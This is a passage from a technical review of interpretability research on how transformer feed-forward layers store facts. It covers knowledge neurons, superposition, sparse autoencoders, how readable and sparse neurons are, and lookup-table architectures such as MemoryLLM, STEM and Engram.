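The plural neuron does not follow the grammatical rule exactly. Zeroing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often precedes a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which reflect how words occur together, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

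They also point out that editing the neurons rarely changes the model's choice. On the grammatical tests, editing overturned at most 5.2% of the correct predictions. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

These low rates are evidence against the idea that a few neurons hold the whole answer, but those neurons could still influence it. A relative drop of 29% would lower a probability of 90% to 64%, and the answer would still rank first. The existence of a plural neuron weakens the inference that a high-scoring neuron stores a fact, because the method gives high scores to any neuron that reliably affects the word in the blank. Neurons for facts could still exist. Whether a pattern of word use counts as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined, which more experiments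 on neurons will not settle.

### Facts assembled over several layers

An alternative account divides recall into steps in different layers and at different positions. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models completed with "Apple".

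They first examined the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name. They used the unembedding to rank tokens at each layer, then counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, excluding common words. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". The model had therefore gathered many associations with the subject, not just the one needed to complete the prompt.

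Zeroing the feed-forward outputs of ten consecutive early layers at that position in GPT-2 XL cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs instead cut it by less than 30%. The early feed-forward layers are therefore the main source of these associations.

The model still has to bring the right answer to the end of the prompt, where it predicts the next word. When Geva and colleagues prevented the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the answer's probability fell by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer wrote an update at the last position whose top-ranked word was the final answer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer's average rank at the subject's position was about 1,000, so attention was doing more than copying the top word from there.

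Attention also seems to store some of the knowledge. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights linked the subject to the answer. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) likewise describes factual recall as several independent mechanisms that each add to the correct answer's score.

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to explain, neuron by neuron, what feed-forward layers do when a model recalls a fact. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. The first two attention layers combine the parts of a name at its last token. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 then turn the name into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport, and later attention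 heads move the sport to the end of the prompt.

The simplest explanation Nanda and colleagues considered was that certain neurons detect the combination of "Michael" and "Jordan" and directly write every fact the model stores about him. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. They replaced the activation of one neuron at a time and measured the effect on several of these facts. A neuron's effect on one fact correlated little with its effect on another. Changing the connections between the layers also disrupted recall, which suggests that the layers build on one another's results.

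They did find a neuron in layer 5 that was more active for baseball players than for other athletes. It partly amplified a baseball signal that was already in the residual stream, and it also responded to other text about sport. They could not trace the lookup to particular neurons, or even to a single layer.

Nanda and colleagues think this was predictable. The fact that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict what George Brett plays, so a model has to memorise each case separately. Training doesn't favour storing such a lookup table in a form people can read, and using one neuron per athlete would be inefficient. Their evidence covers one kind of fact in one model, and failing to find a readable mechanism doesn't prove that none exists. Still, the evidence fits the distributed memory theory better than the claim that a few neurons hold each fact.

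Recall may also differ between models. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) traced recall for 100 entities and found that disabling feed-forward layers reduced the traced effect much more than disabling attention did. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early feed-forward layers were key to storing facts in GPT-based models, while models based on Alibaba's Qwen relied more on attention.

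Evidence about whole layers also doesn't establish what single neurons do. Garcia and colleagues read the earlier editing and probing studies as strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts, but a layer could store facts even if no single neuron stores one.

### Neurons for people and places

The best recent evidence for storage in single neurons comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for neurons that identify one entity, rather than neurons that express one fact. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other subjects, they ran prompts such as "The role of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and picked the neuron that was most strongly and consistently active at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of these neurons were in the first six.

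The neuron for Barack Obama was the same for most misspellings of his name, and the neuron for Paris was the same across several languages. When Yona and colleagues multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, a normalised score for recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

They then replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position an average vector for entities, and set one entity's neurons to chosen activations. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, this put a correct answer in the top five predictions 63.3% of the time, and setting one neuron was usually enough. The rate was 1.8% with the wrong entity's neuron or with the average vector alone.

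The injection experiment is strong evidence of influence and specificity. The suppression experiment is harder to interpret, because multiplying an activation by −3 subtracts three times as much of the value vector as the neuron normally adds. This could disrupt recall even if removing the neuron's output would not. Yona and colleagues also chose the strength of each injection to get the best result, from settings up to 200 times the usual difference from the average.

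Even if these results are taken at face value, the neurons don't store individual facts. The Obama neuron affects many facts about Obama, and Yona and colleagues describe such neurons as access points to knowledge spread over the rest of the network. Some neurons are also shared between entities. The method identified the same neuron for Japan and the Empire of Japan, and another for both Troy and Helen of Troy.

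The results seem to conflict with those from Pythia, where different neurons mattered for different facts about the same athlete. But the models and interventions differ, and Yona and colleagues found weaker and less consistent effects in the other six models they tested. A neuron that can trigger recall when forced to a high activation may also be only one of many that contribute when the model runs normally.

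### Factual recall in GPT-2 Small's last layer

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh argues that, at least in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, knowledge neurons do not store facts but help determine how the layer adjusts a prediction that attention has already supplied.

Balogh applied integrated gradients to 20 factual prompts and, for each prompt, took the 20 highest-scoring neurons in the layer. On average, 7.3 of the 20 were among 27 neurons that Balogh had already identified as routing neurons. Eight of the 27 were in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". If each neuron stored one fact, the top-scoring neurons should have varied more between prompts.

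A random choice of 20 neurons would include 0.18 of the 27 on average. Balogh reports a 36.5-fold enrichment over chance, though dividing 7.3 by 0.18 gives about 41. Balogh acknowledges that this baseline is too weak, because integrated gradients select influential neurons and the 27 are influential on most text. A fairer comparison would be with the top 20 neurons on prompts that don't require factual recall. The repetition across prompts is better evidence than the enrichment, but it doesn't show what the other 12 or 13 neurons in a typical top 20 do.

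Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the correct answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. Balogh attributes this to the neurons pushing the prediction towards common function words and away from the factual answer.

This result is puzzling because, in the score's single-neuron form, a positive score means that zeroing the neuron lowers the answer's probability. Zeroing 20 such neurons together could raise that probability only if they interacted strongly. A simpler explanation is that the ranking used the size of the score and ignored its sign, so the top 20 included neurons that lower the answer's probability. Balogh does not specify which ranking the test used. If it ignored the sign, the experiment would not have tested the neurons Dai and colleagues meant, which contribute to the correct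 answer.

Balogh also tested whether the rest of the layer could supply the answers. For 160 factual prompts, Balogh added up the outputs of the roughly 3,040 neurons outside the routing set, starting with the largest, and used the unembedding to rank the vocabulary. The correct answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. Most of those prompts left little choice about the next word, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". None of the 15 prompts about capitals succeeded, and "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.

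Some of these prompts were poor tests, because GPT-2 Small itself ranked "Paris" only fifth. The prompt where "whale" should follow "blue" is a better test, because the full model ranked "whale" first. The sum of the neurons' outputs ranked it 26,557th, which is good evidence that the layer did not supply the word on its own. A layer can still help the right answer by lowering the scores of the closest competing words, and ranking the layer's output over the whole vocabulary would not show this.

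Balogh also copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital to a prompt about another's. The source country's capital never became the answer in five attempts, and its probability changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Balogh treats this experiment as illustrative because it is small.

The main objection to all four experiments is that they test the last layer, which is an unlikely place to find facts. Recall in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia depends heavily on early and middle feed-forward layers at the subject's name, and attention has usually moved the answer to the end of the prompt by the last layer. If this account is right, the last layer probably adjusts the answer instead of retrieving it. Balogh gives much the same explanation for the difference from Geva and colleagues' results.

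The objection helps the original thesis less, since Dai and colleagues found most of their knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers. But BERT reads the text on both sides of a blank, and its knowledge neurons for different relations hardly overlapped, whereas the same few neurons recurred in GPT-2. Balogh leaves open whether BERT's neurons store facts, and suggests that ROME's edits change routing decisions rather than stored facts. However, these experiments did not cover the earlier layers that ROME edits.

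## Whether single neurons are readable units

Even if no single neuron stores a fact, the slot model could still be right about smaller entries, such as words or topics. That would require individual neurons to have their own meanings. Many interpretability researchers came to doubt that they do and built tools to find better units. Since 2025, several groups have gone back to neurons and found them easier to interpret than earlier work suggested.

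Three properties are easy to confuse. A neuron is readable if a short description can predict when it activates or what it writes. A layer is sparse if a small share of its neurons accounts for nearly all of its effect on any one token. A neuron stores one item if its weights hold that whole item, so that deleting the neuron deletes the item and little else.

Slot memory needs all three properties, but they can occur separately. The position neurons in OPT are readable, yet they don't store anything like an entry. In a distributed memory, a key might sparsely activate five neurons out of thousands, but each of the five would hold only part of the item. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers use "monosemantic", which means having a single meaning, for several such properties, and that a unit can pass a test for one and fail a test for another.

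### Superposition

A polysemantic neuron is active on several unrelated kinds of text. The neuron in Geva and colleagues' model that responded to both "press" and "switched" may be an example. One explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

Suppose a layer has two gated neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and has to represent three concepts: tea, chess and rain. It can place them 120 degrees apart, where the two numbers are the activations of the two neurons:

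tea = (1, 0), chess = (−0.5, 0.87), rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

Neuron 1 is positive for tea and negative for both chess and rain. Neuron 2 is positive for chess and negative for rain. Neither neuron has a single meaning, but later layers can still recover the concepts by taking the dot product of the activations with each concept's direction and applying ReLU.

| Concepts present | Activations | Tea readout | Chess readout | Rain readout |
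|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| chess | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tea and chess | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout is perfect for one active concept, weaker for two, and fails completely for three. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts occur together. This is plausible for language, because any one passage involves very few of the concepts a model represents. Larger layers have room for many more concepts, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

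*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. If a layer with two neurons represented only two concepts, along the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the concepts wouldn't interfere because the directions are perpendicular. Both neurons would still respond to both concepts, because neither direction lines up with a single neuron.

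### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If concepts correspond to directions that no single neuron represents, researchers can try to learn those directions. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and used a sparse autoencoder to extract directions from a small one-layer transformer. Anthropic (2024) scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models.

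A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to reconstruct a vector x from inside the model:

f = ReLU(Ex + b), reconstruction = Df + c

E and D are matrices, and b and c are biases. The list f usually has many more entries than x, and researchers call these entries features. Training penalises both reconstruction error and active features, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each vector from a few features. Each column of D is one feature's direction.

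In the toy layer, an SAE with three features could learn the directions for tea, chess and rain, and its features would be the readouts in the table. It would turn two polysemantic neurons into three readable features, but it would also make errors. For tea and chess together, it would reconstruct (0.25, 0.43), which is half of the true vector.

A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, so it is in effect a wider, sparser substitute for the layer. Both tools use nearly the same equation as the feed-forward layer itself, which raises the question of how much more readable their learned features are than the model's own neurons.

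*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* made this comparison on five models. In one test, a language model summarised the texts that activate a unit, then used the summary to predict whether the unit would activate on new text. In another, one author read ten top-activating texts for each of 200 units without knowing which method had produced each unit. The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

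| Units | Prediction score | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.71 | 6 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Neurons, ten strongest per token | 0.77 | 9 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| SAE features | 0.78 | 6 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | 16 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Neurons in an untrained network | 0.68 | | | |

Neurons do about as well as SAE features, especially when only the strongest activations count. But the annotator found no clear pattern for about 70% of each, so their results are close partly because both did poorly. The prediction score also has a high baseline, since neurons with random weights get 0.68. The result is a good reason not to assume that learned features are better, but it is only weak evidence that neurons are readable.

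Learned features also have drawbacks. The SAE reproduced only about 70% of the variance in the layer's output, whereas the neurons reproduce all of it by definition. For 66% of the transcoder's features, no neuron wrote in a similar direction. The transcoder may have split the neurons' contents into simpler parts or found patterns that the original layer does not use, but the study could not determine which.

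### Describing what makes a neuron active

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata had started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2 XL's neurons, which found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

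A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. Counting each pole as a separate unit removes some polysemanticity. Neuron 2 in the toy layer responds to two unrelated concepts, but only one per pole. Neuron 1 would still be polysemantic, because its negative pole covers both chess and rain.

Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining mixtures come from recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends its range step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could mistake the examples it responds to for an arbitrary mixture, even though each step was reasonable. Under superposition, by contrast, the concepts that share a neuron don't have to be related.

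Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer seemed almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements but the same size and data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused single neurons to respond to several unrelated things, this change should not have fixed the problem. Smaller versions had neurons that responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than to unrelated things.

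The improvement depends on the architecture, so it does not make neurons readable in every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, another early image-recognition network, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

The 90% estimate is also far above the 28% of Gemma neurons for which the annotator saw a pattern. The annotator had only ten texts per neuron, all with positive activations, so any pattern in the negative activations would have been missed. Cammarata's standard is also looser, because it allows a neuron to have small related functions alongside its main one. The percentage depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one function, and Cammarata recommends treating it as a rough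 guide.

Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested descriptions of neurons more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each neuron they studied, they traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later ones use its output. They then grouped its activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the rest. A neuron can therefore respond to texts that look unrelated and still do the same thing in all of them.

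They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and gave it to a judge model, which used it in three ways:

- It predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It estimated the neuron's activation token by token. When these estimates replaced the real activations, they restored 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
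- It wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second and third tests are more demanding, because even a description that captured only the general topic would do well against random text. Writing a text that activates the neuron more strongly than any natural example requires a fairly accurate idea of what the neuron responds to. However, the simulation covered only strong activations, so it does not show what the weaker ones do.

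### What a neuron writes at one time

A neuron's output may be easier to read than its input, because the neuron's value is the same whatever activates it. In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) applied this idea to three objections to reading single neurons: neurons respond to unrelated inputs, representations change from layer to layer, and facts seem to involve many neurons at once.

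They read the values with a method called the J-lens. The logit lens, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, leaves out whatever the later layers would add, while the J-lens includes their average effect. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes how to build one. Researchers nudge the residual stream at layer ℓ, record how the final layer's vector moves in response, and average over many prompts and positions. The result is a matrix Jℓ. For a value vᵢ and a word w with unembedding vector e_w, the two lenses give these scores:

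logit lens: e_w · vᵢ

J-lens: e_w · (Jℓ vᵢ)

In the model whose vocabulary is "tea", (1, 0), and "coffee", (0, 1), suppose a neuron in a middle layer has the value (1, 0), and a later layer adds 2 to the second coordinate for each unit of the first. Then Jℓ = [1 0; 2 1]. The logit lens gives "tea" 1 and "coffee" 0. The J-lens gives "tea" 1 and "coffee" 2 because it includes the neuron's effect through the later layer, which is its main effect on the prediction. Because the J-lens is an average, it can still miss effects that occur only in particular texts.

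In one of Shone and Dunlap's examples, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, and an automatic description of when it activates does not mention John, but its output has a single effect. Its activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so the neuron subtracts its value, and one can find "John" only by reading the value with its sign reversed.

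In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is evidence that neurons are readable by their output, even when their inputs vary. This result seems to conflict with Avrahamy and colleagues' finding that a single value can hold channels for riding, parents and mechanics. But the two methods may measure different parts of the value, since a readout based on the top-ranked words would miss channels whose words rank near the middle.

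Shone and Dunlap tested the second objection by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This supports the slot model, under which it would be hard to explain why layers wrote in different formats. It also suggests that the drift Belrose and colleagues observed in older models may interfere less with reading individual neurons than with reading the whole stream.

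A practical test is to choose neurons by reading them and check whether they do what the readings suggest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by their top texts, descriptions and J-lens readouts, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' values to the stream steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The values therefore seem to match the neurons' descriptions more closely than the keys do.

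### How many neurons a prediction needs

Readable neurons are of limited use if every prediction depends on a huge number of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small circuits, sets of units that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents".

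They ranked the model's neurons by their estimated contribution to this preference, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activations. If m is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m in the full model − m with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that every neuron has its average activation. If the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8 and the averages by 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they replaced only the circuit's neurons with averages. A complete circuit should then leave no preference.

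About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and SAE features did no better. Arora and colleagues attribute neurons' poor reputation partly to earlier circuit studies, which made an unsuitable comparison by using the coordinates of the layer's output, where no function acts on each number separately. Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of those coordinates. Ranking by integrated gradients gave somewhat larger circuits than ranking by RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers for a given input and needs only one gradient calculation.

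These circuits are sparse in a narrow sense. The 200 neurons account for the choice between two forms of a verb, and the averages and the attention layers supply everything else. Those 200 neurons would not be enough to predict which verb comes next.

Predicting all of the text takes many more neurons. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. The chosen experts in a layer together have 4,096 neurons. Keeping the 320 most strongly activated neurons and zeroing the other 92.2% raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect on later layers came from activations in the top 3% or the bottom 3% of its range. This weakens one objection to lists of top examples, since the activations they leave out have a disproportionately small effect.

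inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they have no experts and use the whole layer for every token. In all four dense families the required share of neurons fell with size. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose.

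| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma model needs about 4,600 neurons per token in each of its 62 layers. The average neuron is needed on more than a fifth of all tokens, so a description of its few strongest activations covers only a small part of what it does. The dense models are sparse in that most neurons are unnecessary on any one token, but each token still needs too many neurons for the layers to work like a table in which each lookup uses a handful of entries.

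Two features of the test may inflate the increase. Larger models have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute amount and the limit becomes stricter as models grow. Zeroing a neuron also removes any constant contribution it makes to every token, so some neurons may count as necessary even if they carry no information specific to the text. Setting the unwanted neurons to their average values, as Arora and colleagues did, would avoid the second problem.

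The comparison also makes the Goodfire figure look less unusual. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched a shared expert that is active on every token. Counting that expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the limit, still a smaller share than any of the Gemma 3 models needed.

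The router also complicates claims about readability. Neurons in experts look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But each expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it. If these were mostly punctuation marks, its neurons would appear to specialise in punctuation whatever their keys were. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. So in those models, much of the apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens rather than from the neurons. This may not hold for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, and inneratom-ai have not yet run the check there.

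### Facts as combinations of readable neurons

Shone and Dunlap's third objection concerns storage. They found that changing a few neurons is seldom enough to corrupt a model's recall of a fact, but that the neurons that contribute tend to have meanings connected with the fact. They therefore describe facts as distributed but still readable. On this account, facts can be distributed without neurons being unreadable, though the distributed memory theory tends to join the two ideas. A neuron's value could be a meaningless sum of pieces of many facts, or a meaningful piece that many facts share.

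Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with a large contribution and sorted the 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups. One group responds to Dallas and other places in Texas, one represents Texas, one promotes capitals in general and one promotes "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the top prediction.

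One neuron in layer 23 had a similar role across 50 questions about state capitals. Its description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues could make the model answer most of the questions with the state instead of the capital by scaling the neuron's activation. The neuron is readable and has a strong effect, but it doesn't store any particular capital. It contributes the same step to the answers for many states, and other neurons determine which capital the model names.

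Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 may be harder to read. "Related to the fact" is also a loose standard, because a neuron for cities, states or government would meet it for any question about a capital. The case for readable neurons would be stronger with a control that measured how much this matters, in which annotators judged neurons from one fact against a different fact of the same kind. If the neurons for Austin met the standard equally well for another capital, they would be evidence of shared concepts but not of anything specific to Austin.

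## Replacing the layer with an explicit lookup table

If a feed-forward layer works as a lookup table, a real table should be able to do some of its work. In 2026 several groups trained language models that contain real tables, partly to save computation. Their results show which parts of that work a table can do and which depend on the rest of the text.

### What counts as a lookup

In the strict sense, a lookup fetches stored content by its address and does no further computation. For a table T and an address a,

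output = T[a]

An ordinary feed-forward layer does not fit this definition, because it computes a new weighted sum of many values for each input. Lu and colleagues use the term more loosely when they call the layer a "soft look-up table".

A table can replace a layer only if we can list all the layer's possible inputs. If the only input is the current token, we can run the layer once for each token in the vocabulary and store the outputs, however complicated the calculation is. But an ordinary layer's input depends on all the text so far, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences and 127 trillion three-token sequences.

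The address can therefore come from the identity of the token or the last few tokens, or from the context as the residual stream represents it. A token address is known in advance, so a system can keep the table in cheap storage and fetch rows early. With a context address, the model has to compute the residual stream before it can search for a match.

Earlier trainable memory layers used context addresses. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) found a fast, exact way to search a very large set of keys. Their 12-layer model with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer transformer and ran twice as fast. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) replaced feed-forward layers with memories of up to several million slots. Their layer selects the few keys that best match the stream and sums the corresponding values, weighted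 by a softmax over the scores. This is much closer to the slot model than an ordinary layer, because all the other slots contribute nothing. It is still not a strict lookup, because the layer computes a new mixture each time.

Three designs from early 2026 use token addresses instead. Apple's *MemoryLLM* and the STEM design of Sadhukhan and colleagues change the feed-forward layer itself. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, introduces Engram, which adds tables beside ordinary layers.

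| Design | Address | What the table replaces | What still depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLLM | current token | every feed-forward layer | attention |
| STEM | current token | the keys in some feed-forward layers | attention, gates and the other layers |
| Engram | last two and last three tokens | some of a model's experts | attention, the remaining experts and a gate on the fetched content |

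### Feed-forward layers without context

In MemoryLLM, every feed-forward layer receives the token's original embedding x₀ instead of the residual stream:

new stream = stream + attention(stream) + feed-forward(x₀)

Attention works as usual, but its output does not reach the feed-forward layers. So after training, one can compute the feed-forward outputs for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary and store them in tables. For the largest model, with 24 layers and 1.2 billion parameters, the tables take up 12.6 GB. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts this to 3.15 GB and barely changes perplexity.

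The Apple researchers trained ordinary models and MemoryLLM models on the same 50 billion tokens and measured perplexity on web text.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters not replaced by tables | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 265 million | 265 million | 23.19 |
| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 245 million | 22.08 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208 million | 402 million | 20.93 |
| Ordinary | 737 million | 737 million | 19.73 |

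At 737 million parameters, removing context from the feed-forward layers raised perplexity by 12%. The MemoryLLM model of that size still did better than the small ordinary model, but its improvement was only about a third as large as that of the ordinary model of the same size. The models also differ in width, so this fraction is only a rough guide to how much of the layers' work a token table can do.

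A variant called Flex-MemoryLLM restores some of the context by moving up to three eighths of the feed-forward parameters into a linear module that reads the residual stream. With the full three eighths moved, it performs nearly as well as an ordinary model of the same total size. The layers therefore seem to need access to the context, but much of what they do with it may be linear.

The researchers gradually scaled down the tables' output to see what it contributed. At half strength, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell by 39%, while accuracy on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, fell by only 3%. They conclude that the tables matter more for recall than for reasoning. However, they count LAMBADA as a recall task, which is debatable because its designers chose passages whose last word people can guess only from the wider context. Accuracy on two of the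 four reasoning tasks also had little room to fall, because the full model scored 52% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, and 62% on BoolQ, about the score for always answering "yes".

The tables for the first few layers mattered most, and dropping a later one did little damage. In an ordinary model, the last feed-forward layers are important too. This difference would make sense if early layers mainly add information about the token itself and later ones depend more on the surrounding text.

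### A table behind a gate

STEM keeps more of the ordinary layer. It replaces only one factor of a gated neuron's activation, kᵢ · x, with a number from a table:

hᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × U[t]ᵢ

Here U[t] is the table's row for the current token t, with one entry per neuron. The values are unchanged. The table stores a pattern of activations for each token, and the gates adjust this pattern to the context.

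The change limits how context can affect a neuron's output. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so the sign of a large activation depends only on the current token. An ordinary gated neuron can add its value in one sentence and subtract it in another when the current token is the same, but a STEM neuron can hardly do this.

Sadhukhan and colleagues tested several versions on a small model. Except in the last row, they changed a third of the feed-forward layers.

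| Version | Total parameters | Average score on eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layers | 0.37 billion | 49.7 |
| Table replaces the keys (STEM) | 1.14 billion | 50.9 |
| Table replaces the gates | 1.14 billion | 49.1 |
| Table added to the keys | 1.21 billion | 50.6 |
| Experts assigned by token | 1.22 billion | 50.6 |
| Table replaces the keys in all layers but the first | 3.25 billion | 53.4 |

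Replacing the keys improved the results, but replacing the gates made them worse. Sadhukhan and colleagues explain that the gate has to respond to context, which it can't do when each token has a fixed number. Compared with the version with replaced keys, the version with replaced gates scored almost nine points lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, but higher on three of the other tasks.

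STEM's advantage over the ordinary model may come mostly from its extra storage, since it has three times as many parameters. Its lead is only 0.3 points over a model of similar total size that uses the token to choose an expert. In a larger experiment, STEM scored 56.6 with 6.75 billion parameters, and the ordinary model scored 55.8 with 1.5 billion.

The tables also allow simple edits. Sadhukhan and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The capital of Spain is" but replaced the table rows for "Spain" with those for "Germany" in every STEM layer. The top prediction changed from "Madrid" to "Berlin". They take this as evidence that the rows hold factual knowledge. But the rows for "Germany" could only identify the country, with the capital stored in other weights, much as the entity neurons in Qwen seem to give access to knowledge stored elsewhere.

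### Lookup beside ordinary layers

Engram uses the last two tokens and the last three tokens as separate lookup keys. A table with a row for every possible triple would be far too large, so a hash function converts each sequence into a row number. Unrelated sequences sometimes share a row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table. Two sequences are unlikely to collide in all eight. Engram then joins the fetched rows into one vector m.

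Up to this point Engram is a strict lookup. Two matrices then turn m into a content vector v and a comparison vector c, and the model computes a gate from c and the stream x:

α = σ(norm(x) · norm(c) / √d)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Engram adds αv to the stream, plus a small correction that mixes in nearby positions. If the fetched content does not fit the context, α can be close to zero.

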